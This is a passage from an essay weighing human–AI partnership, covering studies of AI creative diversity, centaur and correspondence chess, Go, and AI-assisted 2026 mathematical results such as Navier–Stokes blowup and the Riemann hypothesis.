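Other researchers disagree about how uniform the models are to begin with. Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and described the answers as two clusters, time as a river and time as a weaver. They called this an "Artificial Hivemind" and argued that developers would have to fix it in training. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same request to 15 newer models and got 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5 per cent of them and the weaver in only 13.6 per cent. The rest included a pickpocket, a glacier and a calligrapher.

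Schaeffer and colleagues also found that prompting reliably increased the measured diversity, so retraining may not be necessary. In the best-of-*n* model, a longer run or a better prompt will bring out unusual ideas if they are rare but present, but no number of draws will if they are absent. Unusual ideas were less widespread than they first appear, though, since most of the rare metaphors appeared only when a model offered several at once, and five of the 15 models wrote nearly all of these lists.

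Using several companies' models adds variety only as long as the models differ. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave the same open-ended requests to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They measured the distance between answers from different companies' models of about the same age. The average distance fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40 for lists of unusual uses for objects, but only from about 0.34 to 0.32 on a broader set of requests.

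Terwiesch and colleagues found that several newer models produced more varied ideas than the first GPT-4. This seems to conflict with the study by Patel and colleagues, but that study measured the differences between models, while Terwiesch and colleagues measured the variety of one model's ideas. Each model could produce a wider range of ideas than before while all of them produce the same range. Liu and Shu also class the study by Patel and colleagues among those whose results may be distorted by text length. It compares different periods without adjusting for length, and it treats each model's whole list of uses as one text. If newer models write longer lists, the lists could look more alike for that reason alone.

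Another argument for partnership is that people should steer the AI. Pedota, Cicala and Basti, in *Human agents, generative AI, and innovation*, model a generative AI as a mixture of "entities", such as different kinds of expert or styles of writing, which prompts can call up. They prove that for any task at least one entity is at least as likely as the whole mixture to produce a very creative answer, because an average cannot be higher than its highest member. They conclude that a person should find that entity by trying prompts and learning from the results. However, the proof does not require a person, and a program that can score the answers could run the same search.

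People may still have ideas that the machine would not generate. Terwiesch and colleagues looked for the closest GPT-4o idea to each of 200 student ideas. When they increased the number of GPT-4o ideas from 100 to 1,000, the average distance between a student idea and its closest match fell from 0.546 to 0.478 and was still falling. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Judging by the earlier ratings, most such remote ideas are probably poor. But an inventor needs only one good idea, and 200 ideas from a single class are too few to show how often a remote idea is good.

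## Chess and Go after machines passed the best players

Most experiments on human–AI teams test one model at one moment, so they cannot show how a partnership changes as the machine improves. Chess can, because people have played against programs for decades under the same rules, and have also played with them in tournaments where teams faced machines playing alone. The record for Go is shorter and mostly shows what people learn from a stronger machine.

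### From Deep Blue to two amateurs

In 1985 Garry Kasparov, who became world chess champion later that year, played 32 chess computers at the same time and beat them all. In 1996 he narrowly won a match against Deep Blue, IBM's chess supercomputer, and in 1997 he lost the rematch 3½ to 2½. He later wrote, in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), that such a loss had always been a matter of time.

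Kasparov then asked what would happen if people and computers played as partners. In León, Spain, in 1998, he and the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov each consulted a computer during their games, a format he called advanced chess. Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier, but with computers they drew 3–3, because the machines took over the calculation at which he had been better. No computer played alone, so the match could not show synergy.

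Freestyle chess let entrants combine any number of people and machines, or let a machine play alone. In the first large tournament, in 2005, human–machine teams beat even the strongest machines, and Kasparov wrote that Hydra, a chess supercomputer, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the surprise winners as two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers and four chess programs.

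Some of the grandmasters in the event outrated the amateurs by about 1,000 points. Without computers, the lower-rated player should score about 3 points in 1,000 games with that rating gap. Both teams had computers in the final, where the amateurs beat a grandmaster and his highly rated colleague by 2½ to 1½.

Kasparov concluded that a weak human with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer, and even a strong human with a machine and a worse process. He thought the amateurs were good at making their programs look deeply into the right positions. Isaacson cites this tournament to support human–machine partnership, but a four-game final won by a single point is weak evidence for a general law.

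The results of the next tournament, in 2006, were less favourable to people. Arno Nickel, a correspondence chess grandmaster who promoted these events, reported in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that the program Rybka came third in a field of about 150 without human help. Rybka's programmer, working with Rybka, came second. The organisers planned to give everyone more time in the following event so that the people could play "a more constructive role".

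### The engines catch up

Business Insider's *Humans Are On The Verge Of Losing One Of Their Last Big Advantages Over Computers* reports that the economist Tyler Cowen thought teams of people and computers were still generally better than computers alone at 90-minute games in 2008. People helped by ruling out pointless lines of analysis and by comparing programs.

The computer scientist Kenneth Regan found a closer contest when he measured the moves themselves. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, he used a later program, Stockfish 4, to judge 850 performances by freestyle entrants and 849 by computers, all from 2005 to 2008. Freestyle entrants chose Stockfish's preferred move more often and took 85 of the top 100 places on that measure. But they did slightly worse than the computers when he ranked performances by the average size of the mistakes. Many of the best computer performances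 came from matches with more thinking time, which probably made the computers look stronger by comparison.

The best direct measurement comes from a 30-player tournament in 2014. In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, Nickel (2014) counted the games between centaurs (teams of a person and a machine) and engines playing alone. After 18 of the 29 rounds, the centaurs led in these games by 53½ points to 42½.

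| Engine playing alone | Games against centaurs | Engine won | Drawn | Engine lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 8 | 26 | 14 |
| Cryptic (private engine, fast hardware) | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 |
| Houdini | 13 | 0 | 8 | 5 |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| All | 96 | 13 | 59 | 24 |

The centaurs moved first slightly more often than the engines did. Adjusted for this, they would have scored about 54.4 per cent, equivalent to a lead of about 30 rating points. An article quoted that December in Slashdot's *The New (Computer) Chess World Champion* put the gain from doubling a computer's speed at close to 30 points. So in 2014 a skilled human partner added about as much strength as doubling the computer's speed. Even this may overstate the human contribution, because two equally strong sides would still produce a split of wins as uneven as 24 to 13 about one time in ten.

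The average also hides that the Cryptic engine, running on the fastest machines in the event, matched the centaurs. This comparison matters most for Isaacson's claim about "any" computer. A centaur team still won the tournament, with 20½ points out of 29, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014).

Of the centaurs' 24 wins against engines, 20 came with the white pieces, so Nickel traced most of their advantage to the opening, where people could prepare in advance. *Portrait of Alvin Alcala* describes how the runner-up did this. He saw another player beat an engine's favourite defence and, because the engine always played automatically, prepared to face the same defence again. This was a real contribution, but it relied on a predictable opponent, and an engine with more varied openings would not have the same weakness.

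People also entered moves wrongly, misread the analysis and used up time, while an engine could analyse without interruption, even during its opponent's turn.

By 2017 these drawbacks roughly cancelled the benefits. *IC Ultimate Challenge Tour 2017*, by a participant with the username Ozymandias, tabulates the results of a tournament with a $20,000 prize fund after about 20 rounds. Two entries that let engines play alone led with 11½ points, and the best centaurs had 11. The entries marked as centaurs had scored 209½ points from 425 games, just under half. These figures are approximate because the organisers had mislabelled some entries and Ozymandias had corrected some results by hand.

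In a separate discussion, *$20,000 ICUC*, Ozymandias still thought that a centaur played better than an engine, but by so little that it had become "a moot point". Thomas Zipproth, who entered with an engine and his own opening library, said that most wins came from errors in opening preparation or from weak opponents. He warned that mouse slips and lost connections would come to dominate the results, so the human partner was becoming a source of random error.

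Choosing between engines was the job people kept longest. In *"Centaur chess" is now run by computers* (Marginal Revolution, 2024), Cowen wrote that engines had again become different enough for the choice to matter, but that a program now made it. This should not be surprising if Kasparov was right that process was what counted in 2005, because a process that a person can describe is a good candidate for automation.

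*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, concludes more hopefully that people may still be able to contribute as machines improve, because the tasks where they add value can change. In chess, those tasks shifted from judging positions to managing several engines and preparing openings. But each shift left people with a smaller advantage than the last, and machines became good at the new tasks too.

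### Correspondence chess

If people can still add anything to what engines do, it should show in correspondence chess. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows engines, and players have days for each move, so they have time to make the engine re-examine a line it rejected too early.

| World final | Period | Games the champion won |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 1960s | 12 |
| 27th | early 2010s | 3 |
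| 29th | 2015–18 | 3 |
| 32nd | from 2020 | 2 |
| 33rd | 2022–25 | 0, apart from a forfeit |

*27th Correspondence World Championship Tournament* lists at least five players who drew all 16 of their games in the 27th final. *Alexander Dronov, 1946-2023, three-times World Correspondence Chess Champion* attributes the shortage of wins to the fact that a player now has to prove an engine wrong, and describes Dronov as one of the few who could.

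Dronov died during the 33rd final. The *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner* (Tani, 2025) recorded 126 draws and 10 wins, all 10 resulting from his death. The ten players who won those games drew all their others and shared the title. The 34th final had already begun in December 2024 with only 15 players, because the federation could not find 17 qualified players who wanted to take part. By August 2026, 54 per cent of its games had finished, "unfortunately all in draws", according to the commissioner's next report (Tani, 2026).

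The strongest defence of the human role comes from Jon Edwards, the American winner of the 32nd final. In *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023), he wrote that his new ideas were "human inspired" and that the computers only checked them. In a 2017 game he offered a piece on move 12, a sacrifice that engines had long rated as losing. They rated it as winning only after he made them analyse the position four moves later. He also challenged people who believe that anyone with a laptop can draw at this level to prove it.

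The example is convincing for 2017, but his own account of what followed is gloomier. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, he wrote that the arrival of neural-network engines had changed everything. He had won the title with two victories, one of which he put down to a clerical error, and finished level on points with three other players. The man who came last lost 13 of the final's 17 decisive games, and the other players lost only four among themselves.

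In one of his drawn games, Edwards did have a plan that he thought the engines could not find. He wanted to force his opponent to push a pawn step by step, and he got the first push after 37 moves of manoeuvring. He expected the next push to take more than 50 moves, but a player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, so he could not use what remained of his advantage in time.

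People might still add something despite these draws. Two perfect players might also draw every game, so a person could improve the engine's moves without winning more games. No correspondence final includes an engine playing alone, so Edwards's challenge remains unanswered. But he blamed the Russian team's poor result at the Correspondence Olympiad mainly on sanctions that cut it off from fast computers, which suggests that hardware mattered more than human ideas.

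The federation has worried about draws since at least 2011, when its congress discussed them. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, put the share of draws at around 98 per cent in many tournaments and announced a trial of a scoring system that awards 3 points to 1 when a drawn game ends with one side ahead in material. The ICCF's Rules Committee also discussed a separate division without engines, but the idea did not win majority support, according to the ICCF's *Report of the Rules Director*. People have not given up on the game, and entries for the preliminary rounds of the world championship rose by almost 23 per cent in 2026.

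### What people learned from stronger machines

Engines also changed how people play without them. Kasparov credited chess software with giving children a top-level opponent at home, even in countries with few coaches. Bobby Fischer became the youngest grandmaster in 1958, at fifteen. His record stood until 1991, and younger players then broke the record twenty times by 2010. Kasparov also thought players were becoming less dogmatic, judging a move by whether it worked rather than whether it looked right.

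Go shows this kind of learning more clearly because machines overtook people so suddenly. In March 2016 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. A 2023 paper by Minkyu Shin and colleagues, *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021. A strong Go program estimated how much each move helped or hurt the player's chances of winning. Professionals made clearly better moves after machines surpassed them. They also more often played moves that no one had played before, and these new moves tended to be good.

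Players probably copied some of those new moves from the programs, and a program used to judge quality will give higher ratings to moves that resemble its own. Even so, the finding is some evidence against the worry that AI narrows what people come up with. Human play became more novel after a better machine appeared, perhaps because players learned from it that some of their traditional rules were wrong.

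Researchers have also tried to teach people a machine's ideas deliberately, which is difficult because nobody wrote those ideas down. AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, learned chess by playing against itself, and The New Atlantis quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, admitting that its makers did not know how it weighed a rook against a knight. In the 2023 paper *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's internal calculations for concepts that were rare in human games and that another program could learn from examples. Four grandmasters then solved puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles, though four people are too few to show how well the method would work in general.

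All of this is augmentation. The players improved, but none of the studies suggests that a professional who has learned from AlphaGo could help it choose better moves.

### How long the advantage lasted

In chess at tournament speed, teams of humans and engines first showed an advantage over engines alone in 2005, when a large event first allowed the comparison. By 2014 the advantage was small, and the best engine was already level with the teams. By 2017 it was negligible. The advantage therefore lasted about ten years, or about twenty if it began when Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. In games with days for each move, it seems to have lasted a few years longer and mostly vanished around 2020, when neural-network engines spread.

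Go has had no comparable series of team tournaments, so any estimate of how long human–machine teams had an advantage is a guess. People still had "some breathing room" at the game in December 2014, according to an article quoted on Slashdot, and AlphaGo beat Lee fifteen months later. If there was a period when the best team would have beaten both the best person and the best machine, it probably lasted a year or two at most. Machines still had weaknesses that people could exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find a strategy that defeats much stronger Go programs, and people learned to use it without a computer's help. A human partner who knew the strategy could have protected the machine from it.

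Twenty years and two differ tenfold, so neither figure is a reliable forecast for invention. Chess engines improved gradually, through faster computers and better programming, which gave people time to find new roles, whereas AlphaGo improved in one jump. A general AI system might improve either way, at different speeds in different fields.

Games also made the machines' task unusually easy. A program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won each one. A program's proposals for new catalysts cannot be scored until someone makes and tests them, and a badly chosen experiment costs money. Chess players did not have to choose which problem to work on, so the record does not show how long people would keep an advantage in choosing problems. The best possible result in a chess game is a win, whereas a battery that is only slightly better than existing ones is still useful.

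Those differences suggest that partnership could last longer in innovation, but chess's clear results also helped human players learn. After every game, a centaur could find out whether overruling the engine had been a mistake, and the best spent years learning when to do it. Scientists who overrule an AI system's choice of experiment rarely find out what the rejected experiment would have shown, so they may be worse than chess players at judging when to trust themselves. Scientists working with AI could therefore lose their advantage over AI alone while they still have something to add.

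## Mathematical discovery in 2026, with and without people

Mathematicians can usually find out whether they were right to overrule a machine, because they can check whether each step of a proof follows from the earlier ones. A computer can do the checking if the proof is written in Lean, a programming language built for that purpose. In 2026 AI systems became able to find proofs that people had sought for decades without success. Few other kinds of research have both a clear standard of success and machines that can attempt the whole job, so mathematics comes closest to a Licklider test outside games.

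Complementarity fits mathematics imperfectly because a proof is either right or wrong. Once a machine can prove a theorem alone, a person can help only by getting it to the proof sooner or more cheaply, or by helping it prove something stronger or produce an argument that people can follow.

Asking who "solved" a problem is also too crude. Someone has to choose the problem, find a strategy, work out the proof, check it, and understand it well enough to explain it and build on it. People might keep doing some of these steps long after AI has taken over others.

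### From useful answers to famous conjectures

Early results in 2026 were modest. Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an AI agent for mathematical research, on 700 open problems, and only 6.5 per cent of the answers that people graded were useful. Aletheia therefore relied heavily on people, mostly to sort its answers.

Paul Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart can grow only slightly faster than the number of points. In May 2026 a model developed by OpenAI found a counterexample (Math Scholar, *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence*, 2026). Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, and people extended the result within a week.

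In July Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had used the company's Claude Fable 5 model to refute the Jacobian conjecture, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. The conjecture, from 1939, is about maps that use polynomial formulas to turn one list of numbers into another. It holds that if a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much the map stretches space, is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial map undoes it. A student can check a counterexample by calculating the determinant and confirming that two different inputs give the same output. Mathematicians had verified this one by the next morning, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’*. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that a brute-force search would have been very unlikely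 to find it.

### The force that most experts left out

The most instructive comparison of the year involved two groups who worked on closely related problems at the same time. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute put them on its list of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, and asked whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can ever break down. A flow breaks down, or "blows up", if its speed becomes infinite after a finite time. For a fluid of constant density with velocity *u*, pressure *p* and viscosity ν, the main equation is:

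∂*u*/∂*t* + (*u*·∇)*u* + ∇*p* − νΔ*u* = *f*

The terms on the left stand for the change in velocity at each point, the fluid carrying its own motion along, pressure, and friction. The *f* on the right is an outside force, such as a propeller's push. The Clay Institute allowed such a force as long as it was smooth, meaning that neither it nor any of its rates of change had jumps or kinks.

Scientific American explained that most experts left the force out because they expected the same answer without it. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain, saw that including it could help. A mathematician can choose any flow, put it into the left-hand side of the equation and call the result the force, *f*, so that the flow automatically satisfies the equation. The hard part is to find a flow whose speed becomes infinite while *f* stays smooth, which requires terms that grow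 without limit to cancel almost perfectly.

Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes how the pair stacked infinitely many layers, each harmless on its own, so that the sum broke down. By 2023 they had done this for a version of the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, but only with a rough force. Unlike most of their competitors, they did not rely on computer simulations. Córdoba jokes that he doesn't use AI because he has Luis. The remaining step was to make the force smooth, and in September 2026 two groups using AI announced that they had done so.

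### Two people and several models

One group was Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had worked together in a personal capacity for about a year and proved that three simpler systems, including the Euler equations, can blow up under a smooth force.

Their easiest construction to picture uses the Boussinesq equations, which describe a fluid whose density varies with temperature. They started with cold, heavy fluid above warm, light fluid, an unstable arrangement in which small disturbances grow. They then added a temperature wave with a very short wavelength, which can be steep even when its height is small. In their construction, a wave with a frequency of 100 million stops growing at a height of about one ten-millionth, when its slope is about 10. That slope destabilises the fluid for the next wave, which is finer and steeper still. They fitted infinitely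 many stages into a finite time, so the slope became infinite while the temperature stayed bounded. To keep the force smooth, they corrected each finer wave more accurately than the last, a principle they also credit to Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

In *Blowup for the Boussinesq Equations with Smooth Forcing*, Alpöge and Buckmaster wrote that they gave Claude ideas from their own earlier work and that of others, and tried various forms of solution with it. They had their first solution on 15 August, and Lean confirmed it a week later. They called the resulting first draft the worst in the history of mathematics. Over the following weeks they proposed other ways to organise the argument, worked through several different proofs with Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and ended with a simpler one.

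This is close to the partnership that Licklider wanted. People chose the problem and the strategy, the models tried variations, and the two people kept redesigning the proof after it was correct. But it is unclear from their account whether the idea that ended the deadlock in August came from them or from Claude, and they might find it hard to say themselves.

### Ten thousand agents

The other group was OpenAI. On 1 September its staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize Problems had been solved. They had been training a new internal model for four days, and they used it on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (OpenAI, 2026) describes what followed.

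Nearly 100 agents (AI models that work through a task in many steps) took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations can blow up without an outside force. That persuaded the staff that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents there from the other problems. A group of roughly 10,000 agents found a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, then took 17 hours to write and check a Lean version.

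The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) on Navier–Stokes. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) estimated that this cost $6 million to $10 million at OpenAI's public prices.

The flow in OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* is a vortex that spirals inward and grows thinner as it shrinks. The rates depend on a small constant, which must be below 0.01. If it is 0.005, then when the time left before the blowup has fallen to a millionth of its earlier value, the core is 1,000 times narrower and about 930 times shorter, and its fluid moves about 1,070 times faster. Energy is proportional to volume and to the square of the speed, so the energy in the core has fallen about 800-fold. The speed can therefore become infinite while the energy stays finite.

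The vortex alone does not solve the problem, because it would need an infinite force in the ring where its core joins the calmer fluid outside. The agents added small oscillating pulses there. The pulses grow by drawing energy from the vortex, and the momentum they carry cancels the part of the force that would become infinite, leaving a smooth force.

Quanta Magazine called the agents autonomous, which seems fair for the proof itself, but OpenAI's staff guided the work. The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any of four statements, two that flows always stay smooth and two that they can break down, and the staff assigned different statements to different groups of agents. They also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, told them about the Euler result, had Codex collect the best ideas from each group for the others to use, and switched the agents to a better version of the model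 when it was ready.

Managing several engines was one of the last jobs that people kept in chess. Most of what OpenAI's staff did could be automated too, and Codex was already doing some of it. The staff's most valuable decision may have been to put nearly everything into one problem. They did so because the agents had just solved an easier one, and a program could follow the same rule.

### Reading the proof

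Few mathematicians doubted OpenAI's proof, because Lean had verified a formal version of it. But Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, told NPR that the 166-page paper "is not written for humans," and James Maynard of Oxford said it had been very difficult to extract any understanding from it.

Tao had warned of something like this on 3 September, two days before the agents finished. eChai's *The Navier-Stokes Week AI* (2026) summarises his thread, in which he imagined a company using enormous computing power to run the whole search in private, solving the problem with almost no gain to mathematics.

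People began the missing step soon afterwards. In *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I*, Lei and Ren (2026) rewrote the part of the proof that builds the vortex, and claimed no original mathematical contribution. Their version of this part alone runs to at least 179 pages, longer than OpenAI's whole paper. They also devised a simpler model of the core to explain why the construction works. A companion paper, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part II* (2026), covers the pulses.

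Mathematicians can build on a proof without understanding it, though. In *Density of Forces Producing Navier–Stokes Blowup*, Cao, Chi and Nie (2026) used the vortex that OpenAI's agents had built, without needing to know why it worked. They took any smooth flow, altered it so that the fluid in one small region stood still, and placed a shrunken copy of the vortex there. The two flows never touch, so the combined flow obeys the equations and blows up. This showed that, by some measures of closeness, there are forces that cause a blowup arbitrarily close to any smooth force.

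### Rumours, credit and hidden human input

Two people working with AI took about a year to settle the easier problems, while 10,000 agents with a little supervision settled the famous one in four days. At first glance, these September results seem to count against human–AI partnership.

But almost everything else differed too. OpenAI spent millions of dollars and had a stronger model that nobody outside the company could use. The partnership has to be measured against the best model, but Buckmaster never had that model, so the result does not show that he would have added nothing to it. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* reported that in November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's. They did so about ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, with OpenAI's proof available to study.

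The agents' independence is also in doubt, since human ideas could have reached them in several ways. The most certain route is the published literature, because the agents could search a stored copy of the internet. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, told Quanta Magazine that Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa were the heroes of the story. The European Mathematical Society said in its *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) that the proof follows a strategy closely related to theirs. It also said that OpenAI's paper cites the two men, but one version of the paper does not mention them in its section on earlier work, so the versions may differ.

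The rumour itself was another route. It seems to have been wrong, since Alpöge and Buckmaster had solved a related problem, not Navier–Stokes. It was still useful, because knowing that someone has solved a problem is a good reason to spend millions on it. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, acknowledging that the company was curious whether its models "could do it too".

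Buckmaster suspected that OpenAI had heard more than a rumour about his work with Alpöge. The two had put their drafts into Codex, and he told NPR that a great deal of circumstantial evidence suggested the company, or its agents, knew more about the work than it admitted. OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before publication. It said it was unlikely, but could not rule out, that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models.

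The parties also disagree about how similar the methods were. According to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, the company's proof follows a method like the one Buckmaster and Alpöge used, while Altman said that the approaches appeared to be different. Both descriptions are partly right. Each group let the force absorb whatever was left over, and each used small disturbances that feed on the flow around them at ever finer scales. But one group built a collapsing vortex and the other an endless stack of waves, and nobody could get one from the other by editing.

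Buckmaster alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked for a rival. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI conceded priority on the Euler equations with a smooth force and did not claim the prize money. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a statement about the "misaligned goals" of AI companies and mathematicians.

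The affair's worst effect on the Licklider test was to spoil the comparison. If anything from Buckmaster and Alpöge's year of work reached the agents, OpenAI's result came partly from the partnership it seems to have beaten.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. It concerns the zeta function, a formula whose zeros determine how the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all the zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, which means that the primes are spread as evenly as possible.

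Alpöge posted 17 million lines of Lean and a four-page statement instead of publishing a paper. Within a day, two independent groups reported "full confidence" in the proof, according to the Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*. He had also asked Claude to write the argument in words and received 250,000 pages, which he judged unreadable.

Levent Alpöge's letter, which thezvi quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes what he and Claude each contributed. Alpöge started from an argument Sergei Stepanov published in 1969, which proved the counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields. These resemble the whole numbers but are easier to work with. Stepanov's proof relies on differentiating a function to count how many times over it is zero at a point, but whole numbers can't be differentiated. Alpöge had seen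 two ideas work together in a toy problem, and he steered Claude towards a setting in the real problem where they might work together again.

There, a chain of transformations called theta lifts could replace Stepanov's counting. To study the primes up to some number *X*, Claude suggested a chain of √*X* links, so studying the primes up to a million would take a thousand links. Alpöge wrote that this line alone would make mathematicians fall out of their chairs, and that there were tens of others like it. Near the end, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me".

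In a footnote he admitted that he was not yet expert in the parts Claude had worked out and that his summary of them "might make zero sense". He provided the direction, and Claude contributed ideas that he could not fully explain. Lovelace expected the person to anticipate and the machine to follow, but by the final weeks those roles had largely reversed.

Some mathematicians saw the proof as a preview of "centaur science", in which people and machines discover what neither could discover alone. There is a little evidence for this claim of synergy. Alpöge had expected to need decades working alone. A draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI runs to more than 900 pages and is still incomplete. Earlier in the year, Anthropic asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the hypothesis with much less help. It failed, but it raised the share of the zeros that mathematicians can prove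 to be on the line from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*.

People without AI had not finished, a model with little help fell short, and a person and a model working together succeeded. This is the best case for partnership in the mathematics of 2026, but nobody designed it as an experiment. The later attempt may have used a stronger model and far more computing power. Alpöge has published neither his prompts nor his budget, so nobody can tell whether his steering or the extra computation made the difference. His timeline in IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) runs from October to 16 November. Better models working alone might have reached the same result a few months later.

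### An algorithm found with no human input

The Exponential Time Hypothesis was disproved with less human help. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle in which the goal is to set *n* on/off switches so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. With cleverer methods the work grows more slowly, but all the known ones still took a number of steps of the form 2 to the power *cn*, for some fixed *c* above 0. The hypothesis was that no method could do fundamentally better. Computer scientists used it to argue that many other problems were hard.

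Refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis required a method for solving 3-SAT for which the exponent in the running time, divided by *n*, shrinks towards 0 as the puzzle grows. Anthropic reports in "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT" (October 2026) that an internal Claude model found the core of such an algorithm on 16 October with no human input. OpenAI released its own AI's refutation on 26 October, with a Lean proof. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in "The Exponential Time Refutation" (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

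If the two companies worked independently, this is strong evidence that the result was within reach of the best models and not luck in a single run. After September, though, nobody should assume they did, because rumours may have spread between them.

| Step | Alpöge and Buckmaster on fluids | OpenAI on Navier–Stokes | Alpöge and Claude on Riemann | Exponential Time Hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
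| Choosing the problem | People | Staff, from a famous list | Alpöge | An open question that people had posed |
| Strategy | Inherited from two mathematicians, adapted with AI | Agents, with published work to read and some steering | Alpöge, then increasingly Claude | AI |
| Proof | People and AI together | Agents | Mostly Claude | AI |
| Checking | Lean | Lean, in code written by another model | Lean, with checks by outside groups | Lean, for OpenAI's version |
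| Understanding | People and AI, over weeks | People, over months | Barely begun | People, within days |

Proof checking is the part of mathematical work that has moved furthest to machines. Translating an argument into Lean used to be the difficult part, but models now do that too. A community led by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard began translating the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 2024 and expected it to take years. Anthropic reported that Claude did it in 11 days in 2026, working largely on its own and writing 13 million lines in the process. People still have to confirm that the statement at the top of the file is the theorem they care about, because Lean cannot check that. This step is important but takes far less work than checking the proof.

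Most of the results that needed the least human help are constructions, including the unit distance and Jacobian counterexamples, the exploding fluids and the 3-SAT algorithm. In a construction, one example settles the question, and the searcher can tell when it has found one. The Riemann hypothesis required a proof about infinitely many zeros, and an expert steered that work. But the earlier work on zeta's zeros was also a general proof, and Claude did most of it alone. The expert may have steered simply because the Riemann problem was harder, rather than because it called for a general proof.

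### Tao's changing assessment

Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, has closely followed AI's use in mathematics, and his view of it changed during 2026. In March he expected hybrids of people and AI to dominate mathematics "for a lot longer". In an interview that month, he said mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure that proving it will require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields.

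By October he was saying that people who use AI for mathematics increasingly need no special expertise. The two statements are compatible, because a hybrid of AI and a person who knows little mathematics might still beat AI alone. But mathematical training would no longer be what makes the person valuable. Better AI would have stopped complementing expertise and started to replace it, even with a person still involved.

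The Riemann proof came a month later and only partly fits the October account. Alpöge had written a prizewinning thesis, had wanted to solve the problem since he was a student, and chose the setting in which the decisive ideas worked. An amateur with the same model would probably not have known where to direct it. But even Tao had thought a month earlier that people and AI might need until 2050 to find a proof, so experts were poor judges of how close one was.

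Others at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians expected AI to take over still more of mathematicians' work. Plus reported that one of the year's Fields medallists predicted AI would be superhuman within a few years at proposing conjectures and definitions as well as at proving theorems. If so, machines would also do much of the work of choosing problems and strategies. Tao was more hopeful in his lecture there, and he urged mathematicians to aim for more than solutions.

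### The attempts nobody publishes

These cases are all successes, so we can learn little from them about how often a method works. Aletheia's record is valuable because it includes the number of attempts. Two other runs have partial counts. OpenAI set its agents on all six open Millennium Prize Problems and solved one, although it stopped most of the other attempts early. Anthropic's unreleased model tried 650 ideas that failed before it made progress on the zeros. By contrast, judging the method behind the hundreds of results OpenAI released at once in October would require knowing how many problems it had tried.

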